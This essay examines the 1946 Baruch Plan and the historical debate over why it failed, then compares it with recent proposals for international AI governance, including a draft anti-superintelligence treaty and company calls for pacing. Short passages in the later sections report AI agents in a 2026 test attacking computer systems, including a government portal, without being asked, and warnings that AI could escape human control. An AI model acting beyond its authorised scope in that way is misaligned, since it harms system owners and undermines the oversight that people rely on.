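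Andrei Gromyko, who conducted the negotiations for the Soviet Union, said forty years later, in a remark that Holloway quotes, that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. Gromyko had no obvious reason to make his old government look less reasonable than it was, though he was recalling someone else's intentions after four decades. His telegram to Moscow in December 1946 is nearly useless as evidence of those intentions, because it only forwarded Baruch's text without comment.

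He also said that Stalin refused partly because he "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Historians who have worked through the American records tend to think Stalin was right about Truman.

### Whether Washington wanted an agreement

Few historians doubt that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that its writers believed their plan could work. Historians disagree about the sincerity of the men who took the plan over, especially Baruch and Truman.

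Shane Maddock takes the harshest view in *Nuclear Apartheid*, a history of American nuclear policy, treating Baruch's version as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Craig and Radchenko agree that it was "never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept, but they put more weight on domestic politics. After the Canadian spy scandal of February 1946, they argue, it would have been "political suicide" for Truman to back any scheme that gave up the monopoly and trusted the Soviet Union. They suspect FBI director J. Edgar Hoover of leaking the story to the press to stop international control. Other historians have suggested that General Groves was the source. Melvyn Leffler, a historian of American security policy, has also questioned whether the plan was a real attempt at cooperation.

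Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely heavily on Gregg Herken's book *The Winning Weapon*, give a less conspiratorial account. They think Truman was attracted to international control early in 1946 but lost interest by the middle of the year, once he decided that concessions were the wrong answer to Soviet conduct abroad, especially towards Turkey. Baruch and his advisers believed their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They expected the country to lead in atomic weapons for decades if the Soviets refused, and they preferred that to a deal on easier terms. From then on, the negotiations were useful mainly for showing the public that the government had tried and for making sure the Soviet Union took the blame.

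Public opinion helps explain why the government kept negotiating but offered so little. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. A president would have disappointed these people by refusing to talk or by giving anything away. The atomic scientists might have pressed for better terms, but the historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 they put far more effort into fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home than into studying the American plans.

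Much of this evidence shows that American officials expected a refusal, but it is harder to show that they wanted one. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, calls the plan a "long shot" and says it was "pretty well accepted" that the Soviets would reject Western inspectors together with sanctions they could not veto. Oppenheimer thought it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Governments often open with terms they expect the other side to reject, and then bargain. Baruch did not bargain, and that counts against him. His delegation told reporters through anonymous sources that it could not accept the Gromyko Plan, and he had told the American public so often that his position on the veto was essential that he had little room to give way on it.

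One Soviet document counts against this view. Dekanozov (1946), in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin*, reported a visit on 18 November from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. Smith, who had just seen Truman twice in Washington, asked to meet Stalin to explain the president's views on atomic control and carry Stalin's views back. He said Truman attached great importance to the question. Oppenheimer later complained that the United States had relied on UN forums without real diplomatic power and had failed to approach the Soviet leadership directly. Smith's request was such an approach, but it came very late, since the UNAEC had already resolved to report by the end of the year. Smith also asked only for a meeting and made no offer, and he may have had nothing new to propose.

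The case that Baruch designed the plan to fail is therefore weaker than the case that he and Truman did not much mind when it failed. The difference may not have mattered to Stalin if he believed that Truman would keep the bomb in either case.

### The errors that made delay look safe

American leaders could be indifferent to reaching an agreement because they thought they had more bombs than they did, and that the Soviet Union would take far longer to build one than it did.

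The number of bombs was so secret that the officers planning to use them did not know it. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee drew up a plan to attack seventeen Soviet cities, which it assumed would require 98 atomic bombs and another 98 in reserve. At the end of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had around seven. None of the bombers' planned bases had the pits needed to load atomic weapons. LeMay, then in charge of air force research, complained that he could not plan properly without knowing how many bombs there were or what they were like. Truman did not have a clear idea either, and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the figure in 1947. At the end of that year the country still had only thirteen.

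The estimate of Soviet progress came largely from Groves, who from November 1945 usually said twenty years. He based this figure on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American purchasing trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output and 65 per cent of its thorium supply. He believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore, and that using it quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques". Because he treated the trust as a state secret, hardly anyone could examine his reasoning. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought he was wrong about Soviet access to good ore, but the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules had kept them from saying so openly. The public assumed that the man with the most secret information must have the best estimate.

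Condescension also led some Americans to underestimate the Soviet Union. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that comparing Soviet and American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". A wartime joke in Washington was that the Russians could never smuggle in an atomic bomb in a suitcase, because they did not know how to make the suitcase. In November 1946 the Berlin press reported that the Soviet Union was copying the American B-29, the type of bomber used over Hiroshima. The US air force dismissed the reports, but three of the copies flew at a Soviet air show the following year. People might have worried more if they had compared the size of the Soviet economy with the cost of building the bomb. The researcher Carl Shulman has pointed out that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about fourteen times the whole cost of the Manhattan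 Project.

Truman had received a shorter estimate before he heard much from Groves. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson wrote in September 1945 that the Soviet Union might need as few as four years or as many as twenty to build the bomb. He thought the exact number mattered much less than whether the Soviets would be willing partners by the time they had it. The four-year figure turned out to be right almost to the month. But by early 1946 Groves had persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time, and one American war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956.

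These mistakes made an imperfect agreement look not worth making, because it would have meant giving up a commanding lead that was expected to last twenty years. With better information, some officials might have tried harder for a settlement, but others would probably have favoured striking first. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that solid intelligence about the Soviet programme could have set off a war, because much of the American reluctance to strike first came from the same overconfidence. Groves's error removed one of the better reasons for seeking an agreement, but we can't assume that it prevented one.

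### What would count as evidence of a missed bargain

Proof that better terms could have changed Moscow's answer would have to come from the Soviet side. The best proof would be a paper in which Stalin or his ministers discussed what they would want in return for letting inspectors search the country. An order to slow the bomb programme during the talks or an instruction to Gromyko to sound out the Americans privately about a compromise would also count. None of the documents Holloway describes is of this kind. They deal with speeches, draft resolutions and the wording of amendments.

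The later record is not much more encouraging. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a control commission with inspectors, but according to an American government summary reproduced by ICAAD, their rights were limited and subject to the Security Council veto. In November 1948, after Soviet delegates had publicly agreed that prohibition and control could begin together, Moscow drafted instructions for them on a proposed system of quotas for atomic production. According to the Wilson Center, the position was that quotas would be useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

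Summerscales writes that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the Acheson–Lilienthal report and rejected only Baruch's version. Documentary support for this claim would greatly strengthen the view that a chance for agreement was lost, but he cites no source. The cables between Stalin and Molotov cannot confirm or refute it, since they begin in late October, after Baruch had been the American spokesman for months. How Stalin regarded the report in April or May of 1946 remains a gap in the evidence.

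The Baruch Plan's American sponsors expected Moscow to reject it, so the rejection alone does not show how Moscow would have responded to a better offer. Confident claims on the subject tend to rest on hindsight. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2005), for example, describes Stalin as "close to achieving his own nuclear bomb" when he rejected the plan, and therefore unwilling to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. But in December 1946 the first Soviet test was more than two and a half years away, and Soviet scientists had struggled that year to build their first experimental reactor, so being close to a bomb does not explain his refusal.

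The better reason for thinking that Stalin would have refused in any case is that the Soviet Union consistently resisted foreign inspectors. It did so under several different proposals, before and after Baruch's resignation, and, as Summerscales notes, for decades under Stalin's successors. Moscow might well have signed an agreement without intrusive inspection, and Gromyko had proposed one in June 1946. But the United States would not give up its bombs on those terms, and its leaders would have been reckless to do so when they knew so little about what was happening inside the Soviet Union. There is no sign of a treaty that both governments would have signed.

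### Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that if one cause had been absent, the others would probably have been enough. They list obstacles built into the problem, such as the difficulty of designing stages that did not favour one side and the conflict between openness and security. They also list weak support in Washington, weaker support in Moscow, growing hostility over Europe and Iran, and considerable confusion among policymakers. Clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have produced an agreement. Even if the two sides had signed one, they think it might soon have broken down, because monitoring was difficult and either country's politics could have changed.

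They do describe some circumstances in which control might have succeeded, and call them "distant counterfactuals":

- The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world. Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.
- The two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, because the Soviets were less expansionist or the Americans more willing to accept their expansion.
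- They might have been equal in both conventional and atomic strength, which would have made an even bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders might have looked much further ahead, or been far more worried about an arms race.
- The United States might have destroyed the Soviet programme in a preventive strike, or stopped it by some other form of coercion.

None of these is a change to the text of the Baruch Plan. Acheson, Lippmann and Wallace had all asked for changes to the text, but Zaidi and Dafoe do not think such improvements would have been enough. The preventive strike fits oddly in the list, since it would have replaced an agreement with force. It was also barely practical. The Americans had few bombs and poor information about targets, and they expected that a general war would leave the Soviet army occupying much of Europe for at least a year.

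Zubok's suggestion is the most interesting, because it requires only Stalin's death, and the hardest to assess. Stalin's successors continued to resist inspection after 1953, but by then they had their own bombs and eight more years of hostility behind them. A new leadership in 1945 would have had neither. However, it would still have had to worry about the American monopoly, and it would have had the same reasons to fear foreigners learning where its factories were.

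Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the episode is a single case, which limits what it can prove, and they accept that one large shock to the decision-makers could have produced a different result. This is slightly in tension with the claim that failure was overdetermined, unless the shock is as large as Stalin's death. They also warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one. They advise putting less weight on the talks' failure than on how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their choices. For example, Groves's estimate was wrong by sixteen years and went largely unchallenged because the evidence for it was secret.

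## The view that the 1946 plans are a template for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policy would have saved the 1946 plans, but their research gives some encouragement to people who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The first lesson they list from the years 1944 to 1951 for governing other powerful technologies is that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival.

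In January 1946 the United States had no plan for international control of atomic energy. By June it was offering one to the United Nations, and by the end of December most of the UN Atomic Energy Commission had voted for a version of it. Advocates of an AI treaty conclude that a proposal that looks hopeless in ordinary times could become official policy within months of a shock.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such support can be "tenuous and cynical". Truman's interest had faded by mid-1946, while his government was still presenting the plan. They also expect secrecy to play an important and perhaps harmful part. The public can push governments towards cooperation, but it is easy to manipulate and often poorly informed. Technical experts can matter a great deal if they understand politics. This advice is about winning support. Anyone who wants a design for an AI agency has to look to the plans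 themselves or to later nuclear treaties, which many AI writers have preferred.

### How the precedent entered the AI debate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what a country or company might do if it got far enough ahead in AI to dominate everyone else, and used the American atomic monopoly as a test case. The United States could have threatened to attack any country that tried to build a bomb, as Bertrand Russell and others suggested at the time, or used its monopoly as a bargaining chip to obtain a strong international government. Bostrom treated the Baruch Plan as an attempt at the second option. He thought Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies would have lost every vote. Bostrom was describing how a leading power might behave and did not offer the plan there as a design for governing AI.

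OpenAI made a more practical proposal in May 2023. Three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people in most fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. OpenAI's version would inspect any AI project above a certain size or capability, require audits, and restrict how companies release their systems.

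IAEA inspectors visit plants that governments and companies own. Lilienthal's consultants rejected that arrangement in 1946, and the Soviet Union proposed something close to it in June 1947. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" are therefore borrowing from the system that developed after the Acheson–Lilienthal report failed.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues compared several ways of governing AI. They found that non-proliferation combined with rules on use was the only kind of multilateral regime with a strong historical record with powerful military technologies. But they also revived the Acheson–Lilienthal report's idea of putting a dangerous technology under international control.

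### Two campaigns that name the Baruch Plan

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024 and is its unpaid president. In a fundraising appeal written before a visit to Washington planned for February 2026, he says it includes ten organisations and more than forty advisers. The coalition is small, spending about $7,500 a month after a grant of $60,000.

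Guerreschi thinks a treaty depends on Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Donald Trump. He notes that Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, and concludes that the main task is to persuade Trump to lead a treaty with Xi. The coalition has written a memo of more than 350 pages on the people who might influence Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Altman and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Truman's government presented the Baruch Plan on the day Trump was born, and Guerreschi suggests that Trump could "succeed where Truman failed".

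The history of 1946 gives this strategy mixed support. An American president adopted a radical plan within months, but the Soviet Union still did not join. Xi's general statements are also weak evidence of what China would accept. In October 1946 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, but he continued to resist the kind of inspection the Americans wanted.

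Guerreschi wants a treaty that would prevent superintelligence and serious misuse of AI, and reduce the global concentration of power and wealth. His appeal concentrates on how to win such a treaty and leaves open who would own AI facilities, who would inspect them and how the members would vote, the questions that divided the UNAEC.

He also lists prominent people who have spoken of the Baruch Plan as a model, though he makes clear that they are not part of his coalition. By his account, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called it "an important avenue to explore" in a podcast in July 2024, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had suggested it the year before. Bostrom is also on the list, although referring to the plan is much less than endorsing it. The list shows that influential people in AI are familiar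 with the comparison, but not that they agree on what to copy from the plan.

In August 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *Cold War to Code War*, which presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to decades of nuclear deterrence and several near-disasters, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. The group takes the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest. It looks for ways around this resistance in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their weapons and checked compliance largely with satellites and other remote sensing.

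ControlAI suggests starting with measures that build trust, such as common technical standards, shared code and third-party audits. An international organisation with more ambitious aims could follow. It would counter the spread of dangerous AI systems and also promote and fund safe ones, so that every member had a stake in it. The Atomic Development Authority would have done the same two jobs for atomic energy, and Lilienthal's consultants thought the second would help it attract good staff.

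ControlAI is less convincing when it calls the surrender of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic". Under the 1946 plans, governments would have given up mines, factories and the secrecy of their locations. Stalin had practical reasons to worry about revealing those locations, since American planners were short of targets. Better presentation might have made the loss less embarrassing for him without reducing it.

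### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In November 2025 its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with a commentary. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to do this.

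The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, though they could admit others. The council would set policy and the budget, appoint a director-general for a four-year term, and oversee a Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

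The main ban concerns training, the process in which a computer adjusts an AI system's internal settings by working through large amounts of data. Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement would ban training altogether.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
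- Below 10²², developers could work without permission.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations to train as the upper limit would allow. For systems that already existed when the agreement began, the limit on further training would be lower, at 10²³ operations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and people could keep using existing AI services.

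Scher and colleagues would let present owners keep their computers. Any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Governments might move smaller groups of chips into larger centres, but the owners could still use them remotely. Factories could continue making chips under supervision, and the council could cap their annual output.

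The agreement would also ban some research. Better training methods would let developers build more powerful systems with fewer chips, so limits on computing alone would gradually lose their effect. The technical body would decide which relevant research to monitor and which to prohibit, and members would have to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The consultants of 1946, by contrast, wanted the Authority to go on studying atomic explosives. The institute's approach to research is closer to what Bill Joy called relinquishment.

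Scher and colleagues model their articles mainly on treaties from after 1946. Their preamble follows the form of the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, and they cite IAEA inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the American–Soviet missile agreements. They also cite an American law from 1946, the Atomic Energy Act, as a precedent for restricting AI research, because it made certain atomic information secret from the moment anyone produced it. That law is an odd precedent for an international agreement, since its secrecy rules made it harder for the United States to share anything in the negotiations.

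Even so, one clause of the draft treaty closely resembles the best idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which was to make an unauthorised uranium mine a violation in itself. If a developer exceeded the treaty's training limits without authorisation, the other parties would assume that it was trying to build superintelligence. In both cases, inspectors would have to establish only what someone had done, not why.

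The institute's treaty is closer to Gromyko's position on the veto than to Baruch's. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities", because no agreement would be worth much without both the United States and China. They accept that either country could therefore stop the council from acting. The article on governance has the council approve special inspections of suspicious sites, which, read by itself, would allow a member to block an inspection of its own territory. The drafters partly make up for this by having the two countries check on each other with their own intelligence services instead of relying on the technical body.

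### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, would let development continue under much looser limits. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in either extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, describes how governments might avoid those outcomes. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, named Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, the group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction.

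The newsletter post Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up Plan A as an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI development, so that each could take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners. An article about the scenario, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, sets out its four principles:

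- Governments would prohibit very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research.
- The data centres that train the most advanced systems would publish their designs and methods, while those that serve customers could keep their work private.
- Several companies in several countries would reach a similar level, so that no single project had an overwhelming lead.
- If the deal broke down, the computers built under it would be put out of action, for example by switches that the rival country controlled.

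The first principle sets a limit like those the 1946 plans placed on dangerous work, but the second and third conflict with the plans. Only the Authority would have been allowed to do the most dangerous research, and the United States would have released its industrial secrets slowly. Plan A would make research public at once and spread it among dozens of companies, which is much closer to the openness that Niels Bohr proposed in March 1945.

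The fourth principle resembles the "strategic balance" in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. If one country had seized the atomic plants on its territory, its rivals could have seized the plants on theirs. In Plan A, rivals would instead destroy the new machines, returning everyone to roughly where they had started. In both schemes, the negotiators assume that the agreement may fail and try to ensure that nobody gains from breaking it.

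### The calls of 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to ask more openly for international coordination. Their proposals are much less specific than the draft treaty or Plan A, and none includes international ownership.

On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the world should ultimately have an international organisation to coordinate leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They give the organisation one paragraph and devote more space to the company's own goals, which include building an automated AI researcher and giving everyone on Earth a highly capable personal AI. They expected AI systems to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Semafor's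 *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* mentioned their call for international coordination alongside a similar one from Anthropic, which thought it would be wise to have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI research.

Altman gave more detail in a newspaper article at the beginning of July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum that would set standards, assess the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models. The offer of access resembles the Authority's leases of reactor fuel, which would have given governments a reason to stay within the system. But Altman wanted the United States to lead the forum. In 1946 the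 Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn feared that an international authority would be American in practice. A Chinese adviser would have firmer grounds for the same concern about Altman's forum, because American leadership is part of the proposal.

That same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about AI systems that do AI research. According to a summary by the American think tank IFP, they called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this work through international coordination. They asked for the means to slow down in future, a smaller request than an immediate limit.

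Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea of pacing in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. Also, during a test at OpenAI that summer, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He proposed three steps:

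- Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of its own employees, to check its safety work. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

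Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in this order. But the step that corresponds to 1946, an agreement between rival powers, is the last and the least certain. His evaluators would also differ from the Authority's staff because they would come from independent organisations at the companies' invitation. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures.

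The subject reached the United Nations in the week of 21 September, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. On Monday, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the meeting took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

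The executives asked for modest measures. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman wanted international standards, quick and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about them. Amodei told the council that the risks were "ultimately bigger than any one company". Both promised to slow their releases if they saw a threat. ABC News also noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing.

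The day before the briefing, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI. His stated reason was that the country was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. In June 1946 the American government itself proposed international control, through a representative who spoke with the president's authority, whereas in September 2026 private companies called for cooperation and the American president refused it.

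OpenAI has since gone a little further. In a policy statement, it promised to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither commitment creates an institution, and both would still need governments to act.

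### Inspection without ownership

The table compares the main elements of the 1946 plans with the AI proposals that describe some kind of institution or procedure.

| Element of the 1946 plans | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project | ControlAI | Altman and Pachocki | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international body owns or manages dangerous plants | No; present owners keep their chips | No; companies in several countries develop AI | No | No | No |
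| Limits on dangerous work | Bans on large training runs and some research | Ban on very rapid automated progress | Measures against the spread of dangerous systems | Slower development when needed | Limits on the rate of progress |
| Outside inspection | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | Published research, with checks by governments | Audits by third parties | Shared safety standards only | Evaluators inside companies |
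| An international authority | US–China council | Joint US–China regulation | An international organisation | A coordinating organisation | Coordination between governments |
| Safe uses continue | Yes, including existing AI services | Yes, with wide access to the technology | Yes, with international funding | Yes | Yes |

All five borrow some form of limit, and most borrow inspection, but none borrows international ownership. The closest equivalent to the Atomic Development Authority is an earlier proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, made in 2023 by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis. The consortium would have been the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would have banned such work everywhere else. Scher and colleagues cite it among the alternatives to their own proposal. They prefer to prevent superintelligence for now, because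 an international project would also lack a way to make it safe, but they mention a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the ban.

This omission matters because the consultants proposed international ownership to make up for the weakness of inspection. People who now propose private ownership with outside inspectors need a reason to think that the consultants were wrong, or that computers are easier to monitor than uranium.

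Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and many thousands of seals. The consultants had no such example in 1946. But Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has so far survived those failures. The institute's staff believe that if anyone, anywhere, built superintelligence, it could kill everybody, so the world might not survive even one failure of an agreement against it.

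### The best case for the template

The most persuasive argument for learning from 1946 rests on how the consultants handled a technology whose peaceful and military uses overlap. They drew the line at an early, conspicuous step instead of trying to judge intentions. The argument does not depend on whether Stalin would have signed.

This difficulty is greater with AI. The same kind of training can produce a useful assistant or a dangerous system, and developers may not know in advance which they will get. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but they write that nobody can predict this confidently before training. A rule about the training itself avoids that problem. The 1946 talks broke down over politics, not technical feasibility, so their failure is not evidence against this part of the design.

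The plan also addresses the fear of losing a technology's benefits. The consultants left the safe uses of atomic energy in national hands. An AI treaty could similarly allow medical systems, self-driving cars and existing services to continue, and would then be easier to defend than a general halt.

Finally, Lilienthal's consultants had to write their scheme in a hurry because Washington had no plan ready, and the Carnegie Endowment's alternative treaty came out too late to influence the American position. Scher and colleagues want an AI treaty to be ready when leaders decide to act, although they do not expect governments to adopt it soon. They include a version that countries could introduce in stages.

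This last argument depends on a shock large enough to change official policy, and none occurred in the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face incident helped persuade Amodei and was followed by a declaration from 22 countries, but Trump still rejected international regulation. Hiroshima had a much greater effect on Washington. The United States was also the only country with the weapon then, so it could decide on a plan alone and offer to give something up.

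## The view that the 1946 plans are the wrong model for AI

When Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, atomic power was not yet for sale, and people already knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima. Some critics think conditions for AI are so different that a plan written for uranium will mislead more than it helps. Others accept the comparison but expect a new Baruch Plan to fail as the old one did, because the weaker power would find it unfair or because governments would not want it.

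### A technology that companies own and people already use

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI, but they began by listing ways in which atomic energy is a poor analogy. They wrote in March 2021, and some items on the list hold up better today than others.

Their point about ownership still holds. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while companies do most of the work on AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked. In 1946 the American government could offer Oak Ridge and Hanford to an international authority because it owned them. To make the same offer today, it would have to take data centres from the companies that own them. This is a serious obstacle to international ownership but a smaller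 one to inspection. IAEA inspectors already enter privately owned nuclear plants, because a treaty can bind a government, which then binds the owners.

Zaidi and Dafoe also pointed out that AI was already a major economic technology, whereas the economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s. The consultants could reserve plutonium reactors for the Authority before any country's electricity supply depended on them. They never settled how an authority could take over an activity that nations had already developed, and anyone who wanted international ownership of AI would face that problem from the start.

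*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, first argues that AI has much broader uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are still the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most have nothing to do with weapons. The commentary also expresses doubt that governments can withhold computer chips as they can enriched uranium. It favours building on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), likewise advise policymakers to concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour, because tens of firms and countries are developing AI.

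Two of the differences have narrowed since 2021. Zaidi and Dafoe contrasted the secrecy of the Manhattan Project with AI research, which they described as international and public. Companies still release many advanced models for anyone to download and modify, but the leading developers now keep much of their research private, and the AI Futures Project has proposed that they publish it.

Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that the accident risks of AI could seem "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic". Officials now have actual incidents to consider. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar cases. These incidents make it easier to believe that developers can lose control of an AI system. They are still much less severe than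 the destruction of a city, and Zaidi and Dafoe listed the lack of such a visceral example as a separate difference.

They expected AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI systems, unlike bombs and power stations, adapt. This weakens the case for an AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority. The consultants could assume that the Authority's own engineers would know how to run a plutonium reactor safely, but an international laboratory that built superintelligence might lose control of it, as a company might.

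Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in what a country gains by having more. Once a country is sure it could strike back after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such point for AI. The commentators in AI Frontiers add that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A government that had agreed to limit AI would therefore always gain something by slightly exceeding the limit. By the same reasoning, though, a small violation would matter less than a hidden bomb.

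That reassurance fails if the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage. The commentators accept that this could happen but call superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept". Scher and colleagues take the prospect seriously enough that they have drafted a treaty to prevent it. The two groups disagree mainly about the future of AI, which the history of 1946 cannot settle.

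Some differences could make an AI agreement easier. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers had less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and knew more about each other. American and Chinese leaders also meet more often. Xi visited Washington in September 2026 and Trump went to Shenzhen in November, while Truman and Stalin never met again after Potsdam. But suspicion is growing. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that an alleged Chinese espionage case involving the chip company Nvidia has encouraged members of Congress who want stricter export controls. The Canadian spy case had a similar effect in Washington in 1946.

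One reply to the critics is that not all AI needs the same rules. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) matches different kinds of AI to different precedents. Governance like that used for nuclear technology may suit AI that could cause serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. AI that poses little risk might need only the kind of governance the internet has. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests the rules on genetic engineering as a model.

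Much of the commentary in AI Frontiers does not apply to the draft treaty, because it is mostly about ordinary commercial uses that the treaty would leave alone. The largest training runs meet Vermeer's conditions for a nuclear-style structure, but only while they remain expensive. If dangerous systems became cheap to train, genetic engineering would be the better comparison.

### A plan that freezes one country's lead

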